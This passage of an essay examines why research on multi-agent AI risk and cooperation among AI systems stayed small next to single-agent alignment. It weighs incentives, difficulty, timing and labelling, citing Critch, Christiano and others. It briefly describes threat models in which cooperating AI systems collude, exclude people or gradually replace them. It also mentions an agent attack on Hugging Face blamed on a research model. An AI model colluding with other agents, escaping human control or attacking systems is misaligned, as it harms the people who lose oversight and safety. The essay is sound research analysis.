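Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment theorist, suggested in 2021 that people could ask an aligned AI to design cooperative AI systems. Even an uncooperative system would have a reason to make itself cooperative if it thought its rivals might do the same. Critch had already called it a "terrible idea" to leave such questions to future AI, because people who had not studied them would be less able to check the answers.

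Carl Shulman, another participant, argued that aligned AI would remove most of the risk in Critch's stories, because honest AI advisers would warn the few governments powerful enough to stop the competition. Another commenter replied that honest advisers can be incompetent. Leaders might see that an AI system is excellent at many tasks and wrongly assume it is also good at military bargaining. The system could then sincerely recommend a threat that starts a war.

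Christiano also doubted that competition would force people out quickly. Suppose the average investor reinvests 99 percent of income, and you reinvest 95 percent and spend the rest on human needs. He estimated that your share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If growth is proportional to the rate of reinvestment, your wealth grows by a factor of 10,000^(95/99), or about 6,900, and you lose only 31 percent of your share. Critch answered that small advantages add up without attracting regulators' attention, and that those who fall behind may copy whoever is ahead.

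These arguments didn't settle the question, partly because the two sides started from different estimates of the risks, all of which were personal judgements. In 2021 Critch estimated at least a 10 percent chance of extinction this century through a race in which rival cultures gradually give up control of their technology. He gave a takeover by a single power at most about 3 percent. Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, had estimated a 10 percent risk of an existentially bad alignment failure if people concerned about the long-term future did nothing extra to prevent it.

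Christiano was also sceptical of most of the technical work on coordination that Critch recommended. Critch agreed that this was a major difference between them. He expected such doubts to keep multi/multi delegation neglected among researchers concerned with existential risk for at least three to five years, and the available counts support his prediction.

### Harm without an owner

Another explanation is the incentives of AI companies. According to the introduction to a 2020 Future of Life Institute interview, *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, Critch thinks extinction is most likely to come from the side effects of competition among many AI systems and their owners. He doesn't expect industry's normal incentives to prevent this.

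Customers complain if a company sells a model that ignores instructions, but if two companies' agents together harm somebody else, each company can blame the other. Critch adds that most legal systems are better at punishing harm when one party is responsible. He also thinks that agents have less attention for outsiders when they have to deal with other agents, which are harder to predict than an ordinary environment.

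A serious danger may look small to each company. Critch calculates that if each of a million AI operations has a 99.99994 percent chance of avoiding some disaster, there is a 55 percent chance that all of them will avoid it. If 100 companies each carry out 10,000 of these operations, each company has only a 0.6 percent chance of causing the disaster, but the chance that at least one of them does is 45 percent.

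Companies worked on agents that serve one owner, and on identity and payment systems they could sell. They worked much less on promises between agents with different owners. Commercial incentives explain these choices fairly well, but they don't explain why donors made similar ones, since charities exist partly to fund what companies neglect. Coefficient Giving, for example, supports only one of the six multi-agent agendas in Arb Research's review.

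### Is the work too difficult?

Researchers who study a single model can run it on a fixed set of tests and compare its score with last year's. With several agents, the result depends on who else is present. The ranking in the Concordia contest, for example, changed when the finalists played one another. Ten models can form 55 pairs and 2,002 groups of five, counting those that include copies of the same model. An eleventh model adds one more model to test individually, but 1,001 new groups of five. Researchers can test a sample, but they may miss the combination that fails.

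In 2020 it was also unclear what research to do. Christiano asked which multi-party risks technical research could address, and another commenter wanted concrete examples of future rules that would depend on such research. Sammy Martin, who was studying how learning algorithms behave in repeated votes, was more hopeful. He had found only a handful of papers on learning agents in social dilemmas and took this as a sign that easy discoveries remained.

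But interpretability also has no agreed test of success, and it is still one of the largest areas of safety research. Research on serving people with different values has exact theorems about voting rules and lost welfare. Difficulty therefore explains the shortage of experiments with strangers' agents better than it explains the small size of the whole field.

### Would better cooperation be safe?

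Both 2020 agendas warned that machines that cooperate well might collude or exclude people. Critch had the same worry about multi-agent reinforcement learning. Its most promising projects taught separately trained agents to cooperate. This might prevent destructive conflicts between companies' fleets of machines, but it might also help machines work together so well that they gradually replaced people.

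Critch therefore directed researchers who wanted to prevent extinction towards fairness, accountability and computational social choice, although he still recommended multi-agent reinforcement learning as something to learn from. His post promoted work on problems among many parties, but it gave researchers little encouragement to enter the field closest to the 2020 Cooperative AI agenda.

Kosoy pointed out that if AI systems are badly aligned, it may be better for them to be bad at coordinating. This is another reason to work on alignment first, because the value of teaching AI systems to cooperate depends on their goals.

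There is little sign that concern about harmful cooperation kept the field small. Critch complained that alignment research also had a harmful side effect, in that it sped up deployment, but alignment research grew anyway. At the Cooperative AI Foundation, concern about harmful cooperation influenced which projects received funding, including one on measuring coercion.

### Was it too early?

Until recently, there were few capable agents to study together. Lewis Hammond acknowledged this in a talk on *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, which he gave while the British government was setting up its AI Safety Institute. He argued that advanced multi-agent systems were coming soon, that they posed different kinds of risk than a single agent does, and that too few people were working on them. He was also preparing to propose multi-agent safety tests to the institute.

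The absence of capable agents can't fully explain the difference, because alignment researchers started before there were any powerful systems to align. Critch recalls that in 2011, after thinking about a presentation by the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng, he became convinced that deep learning would take off and create a need for alignment work. AI researchers said it was too soon to think about alignment. By 2020, he thought many alignment researchers were making the same mistake about the problems that would follow alignment.

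Timing helps explain single-agent alignment's head start. Companies were selling chatbots to individual users well before they had agents that could do business with one another, so they ran into the problems of a single model first.

Some priorities changed once such agents arrived. Google DeepMind researchers published their proposal on patchwork AGI in December 2025, and the company joined the Cooperative AI Foundation's $10 million call for proposals in June 2026. One reason given in the announcement was the expected spread of agents that serve different principals. The call came out the month before the attack on Hugging Face, so it can't have been a response to the attack.

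The attack is a poor test of whether companies now care about harm that no one is clearly responsible for, because all the agents belonged to OpenAI, which had every reason to prevent another attack. OpenAI also put most of the blame on a single research model, so its account makes the attack look less like a problem of interaction between agents than METR's does.

### The same work under other names

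Some of the apparent gap comes from how the work is labelled. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Critch says that "AI safety" usually means preventing sudden harm at a particular time and place. People usually call the principles that stop many parties from harming one another "ethics". By these definitions, some of the work he wanted would never count as AI safety.

The research areas that Critch recommended already had their own communities, and he didn't consider them part of alignment. Economists study programs that set prices, and engineers build teams of AI agents for customers. Work on a safety problem can also become legal work. Koen Holtman, who had worked for a medical equipment company, noted in the comments on Critch's post that such companies must document how they develop their products, and that regulators can keep a product off the market if the process isn't good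 enough. Governments could require the same of AI developers without waiting for new AI research.

But relabelling can't explain the whole gap. Arb Research lists only about half as many multi-agent outputs as interpretability outputs, even when debate and control are counted as multi-agent work. Counting agent engineering too might reverse the comparison, but much of that engineering aims to make agents more productive rather than safer.

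### Telling the explanations apart

Researchers did a lot of work on making one AI system serve people who disagree, but hardly any on letting rival institutions control a system jointly. Companies want to please customers with different values, but they have little reason to give up control. Teams of agents with one owner also received far more attention than agents with different owners, although both are hard to test. Incentives explain these differences better than difficulty or the belief that single-agent alignment should be solved first.

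The belief that alignment comes first is probably the better explanation for donors and the researchers they support, since respected alignment researchers stated it openly. But its influence is hard to measure. Researchers may also choose to work on a single model because they can't find a good experiment on cooperation or because they fear helping machines to collude, and counting papers doesn't reveal which reason they had.

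It should become easier to tell whether priority or timing explains the gap. If researchers were waiting for alignment to succeed, multi-agent work should still be small, because alignment is far from solved. If they were waiting for capable agents, multi-agent work should be growing now. The new funding is weak evidence for timing, but the counts of papers and staff are too rough to show a trend.

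The response to the 2026 call could help show whether the field has lacked money or good ideas. Money was probably holding it back if the organisers received many more strong proposals than they can fund. If they struggle to find $10 million worth of good projects, the field needs more researchers or better ideas before it can use much more money.
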